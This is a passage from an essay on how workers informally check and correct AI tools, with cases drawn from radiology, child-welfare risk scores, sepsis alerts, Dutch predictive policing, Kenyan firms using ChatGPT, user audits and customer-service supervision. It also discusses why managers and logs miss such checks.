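The absence of a mark did not help the radiologists either. A radiologist who found an area suspicious would not cancel a biopsy because the tool had left it unmarked. In one case, a woman returned for more images of an area the tool had not marked, and a second radiologist judged it benign. Relying on the tool might have spared her the visit, but no one could be sure the tool was right without long-term follow-up.

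For bone age, the radiologists had too little evidence to examine. They compared a single X-ray with a textbook that had one reference image for each year of age. One radiologist estimated that a boy's bone age was eight or nine, while the tool's estimate was close to ten. She tried to find out why they differed, but could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again, and kept her estimate. The tool also gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, which was more precise than the radiologists could judge. The algorithm's developers had a way of showing which parts of an X-ray influenced a result most, but the hospital hadn't installed it.

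Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three conditions encourage interrogation: the tool reduces the professional's uncertainty, the professional has enough time, and other technology provides rich evidence. The lung radiologists were busy too, but they believed the tool caught things they overlooked. General attitudes to AI were similar across the departments, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. But the departments differed in disease, images, workload and tool, so the study can't separate the effects of these conditions, and the breast tool may simply have produced more useless marks.

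The researchers warn that professionals who don't interrogate a tool may blindly ignore or accept its results. Nearly all the cases they describe involve ignoring the tool, which leaves the original diagnosis unchanged. Blind acceptance would instead replace the professional's opinion with the tool's. The study didn't measure whether the lung radiologists' extra work made their diagnoses more accurate.

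### Asking what data the system lacks

Child protection workers often have information that a prediction tool lacks, whereas a radiologist and an image-reading tool mostly work from the same image. Since August 2016, staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses hundreds of items from government records, such as earlier reports about the family and criminal history, to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates the risk of later events, mainly that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years.

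A call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the system labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. The supervisor can still override the label by giving a written reason. In this formal design, the supervisor receives the score together with the case report, and so may never form an opinion without seeing the score.

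For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The workers regularly asked what the tool's score had left out. One high score seemed to come mainly from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode it. In another case the score was low, but the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no data on the visit, and the workers chose to investigate.

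The reason for a call also matters. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, and each report can raise the score. Since 2018, workers have been able to enter the type of allegation, such as neglect or substance abuse by a caregiver, but not a suspicion that the caller is retaliating.

This check works best when the missing fact clearly bears on the score. If a father's record raised the score but he never sees the child, the worker has a reason to lower the estimate. But every score leaves something out, so a worker can always find an excuse to dismiss an unwelcome one. Other disagreements arise because the tool estimates risk over two years, while most workers were trying to decide whether a child was safe now. A family can have a high long-term risk without any immediate danger, and the workers had little guidance on how to weigh the two.

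A county in Colorado made the division of information between the tool and its workers much clearer. Its tool, which Grimon and Mills (2025) evaluated in *Better Together?*, uses a family's history but not the current allegation. Teams of about five workers hear the allegation read aloud before they see the score. In formal training, they learned from examples to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history, and not to investigate a family with a long history if the new complaint does not describe abuse or neglect under state law. Allegheny's workers had largely worked this out for themselves.

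### Learning where it errs

Allegheny County published detailed documents about its tool but told workers little about it, because officials feared the workers would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. Kawakami and colleagues found that workers ran small experiments to learn how the tool behaved. They guessed the score before running the tool, then compared the guess with the result. They also calculated a score without one family member, added that person and calculated it again. The difference gave them some idea of how much that person's records affected the score.

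Workers learned a good deal from these experiments, but some of their conclusions were wrong. They rightly believed that repeated reports and younger children tended to raise the score. Many also thought that larger families scored higher. More parents or alleged perpetrators did raise the score, but more children lowered it. One screener said that the allegations had no effect, then watched the score rise after adding new ones. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Comparing two scores shows how a change affected one case, but the same change may affect another family's score differently.

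A software fault allowed a larger test of how workers respond to errors. For more than a year after the tool's launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high, usually by a small amount. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 reports that workers could choose whether to investigate.

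Scores that were too low seem to have misled workers surprisingly little. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigations of the underestimated families led to services more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for the others.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. The formal rule may have contributed, since workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave such a case uninvestigated.

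De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can recognise and correct a tool's mistakes. But workers may not have noticed any mistakes and may have decided mainly from the call and the records, as they did before 2016, giving the score limited weight. The score clearly had some influence, because after the launch the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71% for cases whose corrected score would have made investigation mandatory, while the overall rate stayed around 45%.

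The corrected score is also only what the tool should have displayed, not a measure of the actual danger. Some corrections reflected information that changed after the call, such as the identity of the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation revealed that change, the corrected score would partly result from the decision that the researchers were using it to judge. The researchers think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

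The workers could still consult the original records during the fault, and they had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether new staff would do as well as they had. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, at least four of the nine call screeners had never done the job without the tool.

Some workers there also felt pressure not to override the tool too often, because an internal team reviewed the number of overrides. These workers admitted that they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but was then observed switching from no investigation to investigation because of a high score. Agreement with the tool is therefore poor evidence that a worker found it convincing, and workers may not notice its full effect on them.

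*Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, from the tool's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, takes a more favourable view. It presents Allegheny as a successful example of human-centred design and partly credits agency leadership. Even when leaders support a tool well, the people using it can still lack the information they need to question it.

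### What happened to the families

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions of Allegheny's workers with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. It uses corrected scores and counts a child once for each report about the family.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
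|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

When workers made the decisions, the gap was less than half what it would have been under the hypothetical policy, in which the tool decided alone with a cut-off of 15. The county never used such a policy, and that cut-off produced one of the largest gaps of any the researchers tried. They chose it because it marked the start of the tool's "high risk" band and gave an overall investigation rate close to the real one. Workers had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off from 10 upwards. However, their gap was only about two percentage points smaller than it had been before the tool was introduced.

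For Black families, the workers departed from the tool's recommendations in both directions. They declined to investigate 22.3% of Black children whom the hypothetical policy would have selected, but investigated about 13% whom it would have passed over. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller racial gap to workers judging each case as a whole and allowing for the tool's limitations. In some courts, by contrast, judges' overrides appear to have widened racial gaps.

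A smaller gap between groups doesn't show that the right children got help, because the level of danger may differ between those groups. An evaluation commissioned by the county found that accuracy had improved for children whom workers chose to investigate, but might have fallen slightly for those they didn't. Racial differences in accuracy may have grown. The tool predicted its target outcomes better than the workers did. However, those outcomes included removal from home, which the child welfare system itself brings about, and the workers were mostly trying to judge immediate safety.

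The Colorado study has a stronger design and uses hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's decisions. From November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to have a score available to workers or not. Workers could choose whether to consult the score, and their notes show that they did in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

Children in the group with scores later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with abuse or neglect. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change that was just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, though the evidence for this drop is weaker (p = 0.068).

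The workers achieved this without investigating more families overall or more families with high scores. They seem to have chosen better which families to investigate. Investigators, who didn't normally see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the other group. Teams with access to the score also wrote more often about who was in the family and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score gave workers a quick summary of the family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation. The benefit came mostly in complicated cases, including those where the team wrote that it was uncertain. Several Allegheny workers had also said that the score helped most when they were undecided.

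In Colorado, the score seems to have been useful because it prompted workers to look harder at other evidence, much as the circles did for the lung radiologists. This suggests that a score can be valuable even when workers don't trust it enough to follow it, contrary to the impression from Allegheny. The trial also suggests that a tool can reduce people's biases. Workers without a score were far more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, and this difference largely disappeared when workers had a score. That result is uncertain, however, because the trial included only 170 Black children.

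All of this evidence comes from fairly old or simple systems. The radiologists used tools from 2019, and most of the Allegheny figures predate the version introduced in November 2018. Grimon and Mills updated their analysis of the Colorado tool in February 2026, but the tool is a form of logistic regression, a long-established statistical method. Newer systems can supply written reasons with their predictions. Lebovitz and colleagues expect explanations to make interrogation easier, but doubt that professionals will use them without the time and motivation.

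The Colorado trial also doesn't establish how much the workers improved on the tool. It compared workers who had the tool's score with workers who didn't, and it couldn't test the tool alone because state law ruled out letting it decide without a worker. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the tool. Workers with the score prevented slightly more harm than the estimate for the tool alone, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

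## How checks and warnings spread among colleagues

The teams in the Colorado trial heard each allegation together, so one worker's doubt about a score could reach the others at once. Someone who checks AI alone has no colleagues present to hear their doubts. For example, a developer who learns that an agent mishandles dates can add a line to a private settings file and never mention it, and a colleague may then spend an afternoon finding the same fault.

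In the chain-of-shops example, suppose a customer types "=leave with neighbour" as a delivery note, and the branch manager's spreadsheet shows an error code instead. The table shows, step by step, how this discovery becomes a rule for the coding agent.

| Step | What should happen | How the discovery can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The manager wonders why the note is missing | She assumes the customer typed nonsense |
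| Telling | She reports it to the developer | She only tells the manager of the next branch, who learns to skip such cells |
| Testing | The developer makes up more orders and finds that the equals sign is the cause | The developer opens the file in a text editor, sees a normal note and closes the report |
| Recording | The team adds an automated test and a line in the instruction file | The line goes into one agent's file, but a colleague's agent reads another |
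| Updating | Someone revises the rule when the software changes | The rule outlives the fault, and nobody remembers the reason for it |

Workers often help each other by telling only the next branch about a fault, but this makes the fault easier to tolerate and the developer less likely to hear about it. Testing matters because people can pass on a mistaken rule, such as the Allegheny workers' belief about larger families, as easily as a correct one.

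A research team developing a chatbot to prevent eating disorders routinely took most of these steps. According to *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, seven of the researchers divided up the transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020, reviewing more than 150,000 messages in all. Each looked for faulty or harmful replies and took them to the group, which discussed solutions in weekly meetings and tracked whether someone had made the changes. The team could rewrite most replies without waiting for the technology company. But it had no written standard for what to report, so a reply that seemed harmless to the one person reading it might never reach the meeting.

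### Nurses who had to make an alarm credible

Nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had to pass on an AI system's warnings without being able to explain them. The system, Sepsis Watch, uses deep learning to estimate each emergency department patient's risk of sepsis, a deadly but treatable complication of infection that doctors can find hard to recognise early. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how the hospital fitted the system into its work, which they studied for two years, according to PS News (2023).

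The formal design assigned monitoring to rapid response nurses, who normally go to patients whose condition suddenly worsens. A nurse watched the list of patients at risk, read the record of anyone the system had flagged, and phoned the emergency doctor, who decided on treatment. But doctors were used to giving nurses instructions, and now a nurse from another department was phoning to suggest they had missed something.

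Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. The nurse Dina Sarro told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when they asked why the system had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how nurses worked around this by drawing on their knowledge of the team's schedules, which helps a nurse avoid phoning when nobody can listen. They also looked in the patient's record for clinical reasons to support the call, since a doctor can act on a falling blood pressure and a recent operation but can do little with a risk score.

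Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", because the new system had disrupted relations among staff, and the nurses had to mend them. It is also articulation work in Strauss's sense, because the hospital had assigned the phone calls but the nurses worked out how to make doctors take them seriously.

Their solution can make the evidence seem stronger than it is, because the system's estimate already draws on vital signs and laboratory results. If a nurse reports a high score and then mentions low blood pressure to support it, the doctor may hear two separate reasons for concern, even though the low blood pressure contributed to the score. The doctor can still examine the patient, which limits the damage. Elish and Watkins show that the nurses' work kept the system in use, but they did not test whether it led to better decisions about patients.

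### Police staff who rewrote the forecasts

In the Netherlands, police staff in a similar position gained much more influence. The Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, predicted where and when burglaries and other common crimes were most likely in the coming week. It used 47 variables, such as the number of recent burglaries and the average house price. It marked risky areas in colour on a map but didn't show why they were risky.

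Police managers rarely looked at the map and left it to intelligence officers, back-office staff who had mostly searched databases on request. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) draws on 565 hours of observing these officers at work in a large-city station from October 2016 to April 2019.

At first the officers copied out every prediction, which meant choosing a time slot from a menu 168 times for each overview. The managers found the lists too long and ignored them. So the officers asked patrol officers about the streets listed and searched old crime reports. They then cut the list from an average of 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations, deleting whatever seemed implausible, such as a predicted burglary when there had been none the week before.

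That deletion rule is hard to defend. Managers already know where last week's burglaries happened, and a prediction is most useful when it identifies other places. The officers would have needed to compare the deleted predictions with later burglaries to justify the rule.

Another of their corrections had a better basis. People who come home from work to find they have been burgled often report a period, such as 08:00 to 18:00. The officers concluded from the crime reports that CAS counted such a burglary as happening at 08:00, which would explain why it predicted so many in the morning. If ten households report that period, counting only the start puts all ten burglaries at 08:00, whereas spreading each report evenly over the ten hours gives an expected count of one per hour. Criminologists use the second method, called aoristic analysis.

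The officers suggested a different method, but the data scientists who had built CAS replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven" one. When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car break-ins where cars weren't allowed, a data scientist insisted that the place was a car park. The two groups worked in different buildings and met about twice a year. Only the data scientists could have corrected CAS for every station, and they didn't act on the officers' discoveries.

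Discoveries spread more easily among intelligence officers. Officers from different stations met regularly to compare problems, and by the end of the study they agreed that they needed to replace the predictions with their own analysis. At the station in the study, the officers had local IT staff build an Excel tool that used the whole reported period and showed them how it found each pattern. They now consulted CAS mainly to confirm what they already thought.

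The managers didn't know about the change. The head of the intelligence department wanted to "keep these choices away from police management", and the managers showed little curiosity, looking at their phones during presentations and then usually following the advice on the single slide. Because they saw only a recommendation, they had nothing to compare it with, whereas a doctor at Duke who doubted a nurse could go and see the patient.

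This secrecy also made CAS impossible to evaluate. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year while the officers were already deleting and reinterpreting its predictions, and the station won a national award. Managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg and colleagues point out that criminals may have moved on to other crimes. Even if better policing caused the fall, nobody could tell how much of it was due to CAS and how much to the officers who edited its predictions.

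The officers also bypassed one of the system's safeguards, apparently to be helpful. The police had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling. But managers wanted more concrete advice, so the officers' reports to them began to include possible suspects who had been active nearby. CAS itself still excluded this data, but a prediction about a street could then become a reason to watch a particular person.

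The officers could correct CAS because they knew the crime reports and the needs of the police better than the data scientists did. For the same reason, nobody else was in a good position to notice the officers' mistakes. An earlier paper from the project, Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman's *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, found that staff meant to support the police were increasingly steering them. Fest et al. (2023) discuss a broader shift of influence from officials who deal with citizens to the professionals who build and manage data systems. At this station, much of the influence went to people who neither dealt with citizens nor built or managed the data systems.

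### Checks before work reaches a client

Colleagues can settle a dispute about an AI system more easily when they already agree on an authority. One law firm in Kenya relied on official records in this way before anyone there used ChatGPT. Its librarian checked with the official Gazette and the government printers whether Parliament had changed the legislation the firm relied on. A partner who thought ChatGPT was too out of date for legal research told staff to use it only as a starting point and then go back to statutes, government reports and parliamentary records.

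*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement, which came up in one of 21 interviews with 27 workers at small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The paper calls what workers do to make an AI-assisted draft defensible before it goes to a client "release work". At the law firm, part of that work relied on an existing job. A trainee who finds that ChatGPT has cited a repealed section doesn't have to persuade anyone that the Gazette is right. However, the librarian's check can't show whether the AI has misread a law that is still in force.

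Most of the other people interviewed described checks they did alone. A financial consultant gave three AI tools the same prompt and compared the answers. A sales manager found that the links an AI gave as sources led nowhere, even though the answer seemed right, and had to find real sources in case a client questioned the claim. Workers also corrected drafts that assumed American conditions or mishandled local words. People elsewhere might not think to put such faults on a checklist, because they would never run into them.

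Some firms required staff to check AI output but did not assign the job to anyone in particular. The head of an outdoor recreation company said "someone has to check" the facts before staff use a draft. A manager interviewed for *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (2026) said AI output "remained the responsibility of the team rather than the tool". Such rules stop people from blaming the software, but when the whole team is responsible, each member can assume somebody else has checked the output.

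The interviews in Kenya and Nigeria took place between July and October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and some participants used a version whose knowledge ended in 2021. Newer tools can search for recent legislation, but the partner also wanted the provider to commit to checking parliamentary reports and updating the information. Abdulhamid and colleagues relied on workers' own accounts and did not count how many errors the checks caught.

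### Users who test a system together

People who don't share an employer can also pool what they notice. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied cases in which ordinary users exposed a system's harmful behaviour. Typically, one person noticed something odd and publicised it, others offered explanations and ran tests, and sometimes the company made a change.

Twitter's photo previews are one example. In September 2020, a white user posted pictures of himself with a Black colleague and noticed that the automatic crop kept showing only his face. Other users then tried long images with a white politician at one end and a Black politician at the other. They swapped the positions and changed the colour of the ties to rule out other explanations. Twitter had tested the software for bias before releasing it and found none.

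The users' tests weren't a fair sample, because people tend to share the most striking results. Twitter's own analysis in 2021 found a smaller effect than the viral pictures suggested, a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people. It also found an 8% departure in favour of women. The users had found a real problem, but nobody could have measured an effect of that size from a handful of photographs. Twitter then stopped cropping most photos automatically in its mobile apps.

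Shen and colleagues chose cases that had become public, so their work can't show how many discoveries attracted no attention. Employees also have fewer people to test with and may not be free to post a confidential system's output online.

Later research has tried to make users' findings more useful to developers. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built WeAudit, a system for examining generative AI individually and together. In a three-week study, it helped users notice possible harms and describe them in ways professional developers could act on. Companies have also begun recruiting users for this work.

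The eating disorder chatbot shows why users may still need to check a system after experts have done so. By 2023 it was running on the US National Eating Disorders Association's website under the name Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, an activist, asked it some questions and published its answers, which included advice on cutting calories. The association took the chatbot offline. NPR reported that the company operating Tessa had added a generative AI feature the year before. The researchers had spent months reviewing replies prewritten by people, and that review could not cover replies the new feature would generate.

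### One supervisor per conversation

Companies can assign oversight much more clearly in customer service. When Alibaba introduced an AI agent for routine customer chats in 2024, it assigned each chat to an employee who monitored the conversation, stepped in when necessary, and remained responsible for serving the customer (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026). Coding agents likewise send permission prompts to whoever is using them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that this blurs the line between user and overseer.

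The EU AI Act doesn't require a single overseer, and *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) says either an individual or a team can do the work. Assigning each chat to one person makes it clearer who should step in than a general rule that someone has to check. But that person sees only a small part of what the system does.

Suppose 100 supervisors each handle 50 chats a day, and the AI gives the wrong refund deadline in one chat out of 200. That makes about 25 wrong answers a day. If they occur at random, about 78 supervisors will see none, 20 will see one, and only two or three will see more than one. Almost everyone who notices the mistake can correct it for that customer and reasonably assume it was an isolated slip, so the pattern becomes obvious only when supervisors tell each other what they have seen.

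The customer service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) makes that comparison part of the job. When the AI can't resolve a conversation, a support employee takes over and sees the customer's question, the AI's attempted answer and the help entries it found. While helping the customer, the employee can mark which entry would have solved the problem. The record then shows whether the AI failed to find the right entry or found it but chose another. These two failures need different fixes.

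These corrections go into a review queue and a collection of past conversations that developers can use to test changes. They don't change the system immediately, so one employee's mistake doesn't automatically become a rule for everyone. Oversight is thus continuous and divided between support staff who notice problems and others who decide what to change. But employees only see the conversations that the AI hands over. If it confidently gives the wrong refund deadline and the customer believes it, that conversation doesn't reach the queue.

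## Why designers and managers miss these practices

Designers and managers learn about oversight mainly from logs, finished work, conversations with staff and published research, and informal checks can be missing from all four. When a support employee clicks a button to mark the help entry that would have solved a customer's problem, the click leaves a record. Most informal checks have no such button and happen in another program, on the phone or in someone's head.

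### What a log leaves out

*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) argues that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People recognise work by indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and these indicators change with the setting. The podcast Talking About Organizations summarises the article's cases as ones in which an observer may see the product but not the worker, the worker but not the product, or neither. Checking AI output can be hard to notice even when both the worker and the product are visible. A manager can watch an employee at a desk and read the finished report without learning that the employee spent the afternoon comparing the AI's draft with its sources.

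Suppose a furniture shop uses AI to propose refunds, and two employees, Amina and Ben, approve or change them. The software logs each decision, how long the case was open, and the reason for any change. Amina and Ben each review the same three refunds, and their logs are identical.

| Log entry for both | What Amina did | What Ben did |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 1: approved after 45 seconds | Compared the amount with the receipt in the accounts program | Scrolled up and down while chatting to a colleague |
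| Refund 2: approved after 45 seconds | Recalled that the warehouse had phoned to confirm the return | Assumed the AI had confirmed the return |
| Refund 3: cut by £20, "wrong amount" | Recalculated it and found that the AI had counted a £20 delivery charge twice | Thought it looked high and took off a round sum |

Customers also receive the same refunds from both employees. The difference would matter only when the AI proposed a wrong refund, such as one for a sofa that nobody returned. Amina would notice that the warehouse hadn't phoned, while Ben would probably approve it. The approval rate wouldn't help the manager tell them apart, since it also depends on how many of the AI's proposals are wrong. More detailed tracking could even mislead the manager. Amina leaves the refund window to open the accounts program, so Ben would seem more attentive if the tracker measured activity in that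 window.

Many workplaces also ask for reasons only when someone disagrees with the AI. Allegheny County's supervisors had to explain in writing why they overrode a mandatory screen-in, but not why they followed one. A recruiting director interviewed in *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) said that once the AI has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". When workers don't have to explain why they agreed, the record looks the same whether or not they investigated first.

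AI agents produce much longer logs, but these mostly describe the agent. Passi and Singh found the relevant records scattered across plans, action traces, tool calls and memory, and users often couldn't tell from them why an agent had chosen a tool or changed its strategy. The logs contain even less about the user. The fruit fly researcher checked that the left and right legs alternated by looking at a simple plot rather than using a built-in monitoring feature. A log might show that the plot existed, but not that he looked at it or what he knew about how flies walk.

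### Corrected errors disappear

Finished work is a poor guide to checking for a different reason. Imagine that an AI tool writes 100 product descriptions, 12 of which contain a mistake, and an employee corrects 11 of those before publication. Customers see one faulty description:

visible error rate = AI's error rate × share of errors missed = 12% × 1/12 = 1%.

A manager who sees only the published descriptions may conclude that the tool is 99% accurate and that reviewing its work is a waste of time. But without the review, the next 100 descriptions would contain about 12 mistakes. The same 1% error rate could come from a tool that makes mistakes in 2% of descriptions and an employee who misses half of them. The manager would need the uncorrected drafts to tell the two situations apart.

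Lucy Suchman described the wider problem in *Making Work Visible* (1995, republished in 2016). The better people do many kinds of service work, the less those who benefit notice it.

Data annotators in sub-Saharan Africa corrected software's errors when labeling video used to train AI. According to Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings*, they outlined an object in one frame, and software predicted its outline in many later frames. When the predictions were wrong, the annotators had to wait for the software to finish, then find and fix each error. Many would rather have done those tasks by hand, although a strong majority preferred having the software overall. A client who receives the corrected video cannot tell which outlines the software produced and which ones a person corrected.

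Users can also do part of the AI's work before it starts. The team in the fruit fly laboratory debated how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt when testing an agent. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made data-handling functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that the longer prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. The agent would then seem competent partly because the scientists had already made the difficult decisions. A company that judges a coding agent by its best developers' results runs the same risk, since those developers may have written careful specifications first.

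Managers may be especially likely to give the tool too much credit. In a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, by the workplace research company Charter, a third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). This may be because managers more often see AI output after somebody has corrected it, but the survey didn't test this. Managers may instead use AI for tasks it does better.

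### Why workers keep quiet

Employees may not tell a manager what they check, even when asked. To report three errors in a ChatGPT draft, an employee has to admit using ChatGPT, and that can hurt them at work.

Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues measured the trust workers lose by using AI in six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the game used in the first four. People recruited as subordinates wrote a social media post and reported how many minutes it had taken. Managers acting as their temporary supervisors never saw the post and learned only whether detection software had classified it as the worker's own writing, AI-generated or plagiarised. They then chose whether to rely on the reported time or pay to verify it.

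A supervisor who relied on an honest report earned $1.50, but one who relied on an exaggerated report earned nothing. Verifying reduced the bonus to $1.00. If *p* is the chance that the report is honest, relying pays better on average when

1.50 × *p* > 1.00, or *p* > 2/3.

In the first study, of 392 full-time managers, the estimated probability of relying on the report was 68% when the worker had written the post, 24% when AI had generated it and 11% when the worker had copied it from someone else. Supervisors who used AI themselves also trusted AI users less, and the importance of the task made no difference.

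Under the game's payoffs, a supervisor who thought a worker was 60% likely to be honest would still do better to check, so checking doesn't mean the supervisor thought the worker was lying. AI also gives people a reason to exaggerate their working time, because it can write a post in seconds. But trust measured by ordinary survey questions fell too, so the effect seems to go beyond suspicion about time. The game gave no information about whether the worker had checked the AI's text, so it can't show how a manager would react to someone who said, "I used AI, and here are the mistakes I found."

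Permission to use AI didn't remove the penalty. According to Avi Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, it stopped being statistically significant only when the organisation explicitly encouraged AI use, though a smaller penalty could have remained undetected. Blizovsky also reports that the sixth study took place outside the game, among academic supervisors who assessed real work by graduate students. University of Arizona researchers wrote in The Conversation (2025) that people who disclose AI use at work lose trust, and they expected the loss to shrink where colleagues accept AI as normal. The finding about encouragement fits that expectation.

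*Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 36% of AI users in the Charter survey said they had hidden their use from a manager, colleague or client, most often for fear of seeming incompetent. A separate survey of 2,037 working US adults suggests that concealment is declining. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The software vendor WalkMe commissioned that survey. Both surveys depend on people admitting to something they had wanted to hide, so the true figures could be higher.

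Neither survey covered hidden checks. Someone who conceals AI use from one client may discuss it freely with a manager, and many people who conceal it may not check the output. But employees who hide their AI use from a manager can hardly report the tool's faults to that manager. The manager then hears about AI mainly from people who use it openly, and misses some of the mistakes that others have found.

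### Answering for a decision made elsewhere

Employees who use an AI system openly may still have no authority to change what it does. Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management at their workplaces, where the workers also demonstrated the systems they used. The five finance workers dealt with customers whose loans an automated system had approved or refused. One said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it".

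Staff often found it hard to explain the system's decisions to customers. One loan officer had two customers in very similar situations, one of whom had referred the other, and the system approved only one. He could do little except apologise. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters. In these cases, their experience suggested that the system had left out important context, but they had few ways to add it or change the recommendation.

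Lee, Lee and Mutlu use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations where workers remain answerable for an outcome after some or all of the power to decide it has moved to an AI system. The asymmetry helps to hide informal oversight, because workers who can't correct a decision inside the system have to make up for it outside. For example, a banker may help a rejected customer work out what to change before applying again. The system records the refusal and perhaps a later approval, but not the banker's help.

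The doctors in the study, by contrast, could reject an AI suggestion and were responsible for the diagnosis, so they mostly wanted help verifying what the software had found. However, all the doctors used AI as an assistant, while all the finance workers had to explain its decisions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of authority from other differences between hospitals and banks. The researchers also didn't interview the executives or designers who had set up these arrangements. The other half of the interview sessions was reported in a 2024 paper, so the interviews predate the recent spread of AI agents at work.

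When such an arrangement fails, the worker can end up in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve's light in the control room showed only whether the system had commanded the valve to close, not whether it had closed. The operators believed the valve was shut. A presidential commission called their actions the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident, though it also criticised their training, the procedures and the control room's design.

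An inquiry that stops at "operator error" can leave in place a misleading indicator light that contributed to the error. Similarly, if a company disciplines the employee who approved a bad AI output and closes the case, the system's designers can miss the fault that produced it. Colleagues who work around the fault then have another reason to keep quiet, because describing the workaround would show that they knew about the problem.

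The moral crumple zone applies only to people who lacked a reasonable chance to prevent the failure. It doesn't apply to Ben, who had the receipt, the time and the authority to change a refund but chose not to look. A manager has to know what a reviewer could see and do before deciding whether the term applies.

Managers may lack that knowledge themselves. Lee, Lee and Mutlu cite another 2026 study, by Furkan Özdemir and colleagues, in which frontline supervisors were accountable for algorithmic decisions that they could neither fully understand nor contest. Such a supervisor can't explain the system to staff and can offer little help when they report a problem with it.

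### What researchers and designers can count

Research could reveal these practices, but Passi and Singh observe that most research on human oversight of AI favours checking after the work is done, as do many of the agent systems they examined. Checking an output's accuracy is one of the simplest forms of oversight to study, because a researcher can plant ten errors and count how many each participant finds.

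That method leaves out people who prevent errors or limit their effects. In Anthropic's test, a tester who approved the planted command had failed. At work, a developer might approve commands quickly because the agent runs in a sandbox with no real data, which could be a sensible use of limited attention. Researchers can credit this choice only if participants can build the sandbox themselves, and most experiments give everyone the same fixed environment so that the results are comparable.

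Experimenters use tasks with known right answers because they otherwise can't tell whether a check worked. In a field study, by contrast, Lebovitz and colleagues described how radiologists questioned AI results, but not whether the questioning improved their diagnoses. Field studies can still reveal checks that no experimenter thought of. A designer who reads only the experiments will know a lot about how people spot errors on a screen but little about what they do to avoid having to spot them.

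Product designers are under similar pressure. Passi and Singh argue that many monitoring displays are designed around the information a system can easily supply rather than what a user needs to notice. A scrolling list of an agent's tool calls is easy to produce, but it doesn't help a user see that the agent is building on a false claim from one of those tools. The user may therefore ignore the list and check something else. The designer, who can measure how often people open the list, may then conclude that they aren't supervising the agent.

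### When a workaround looks like disobedience

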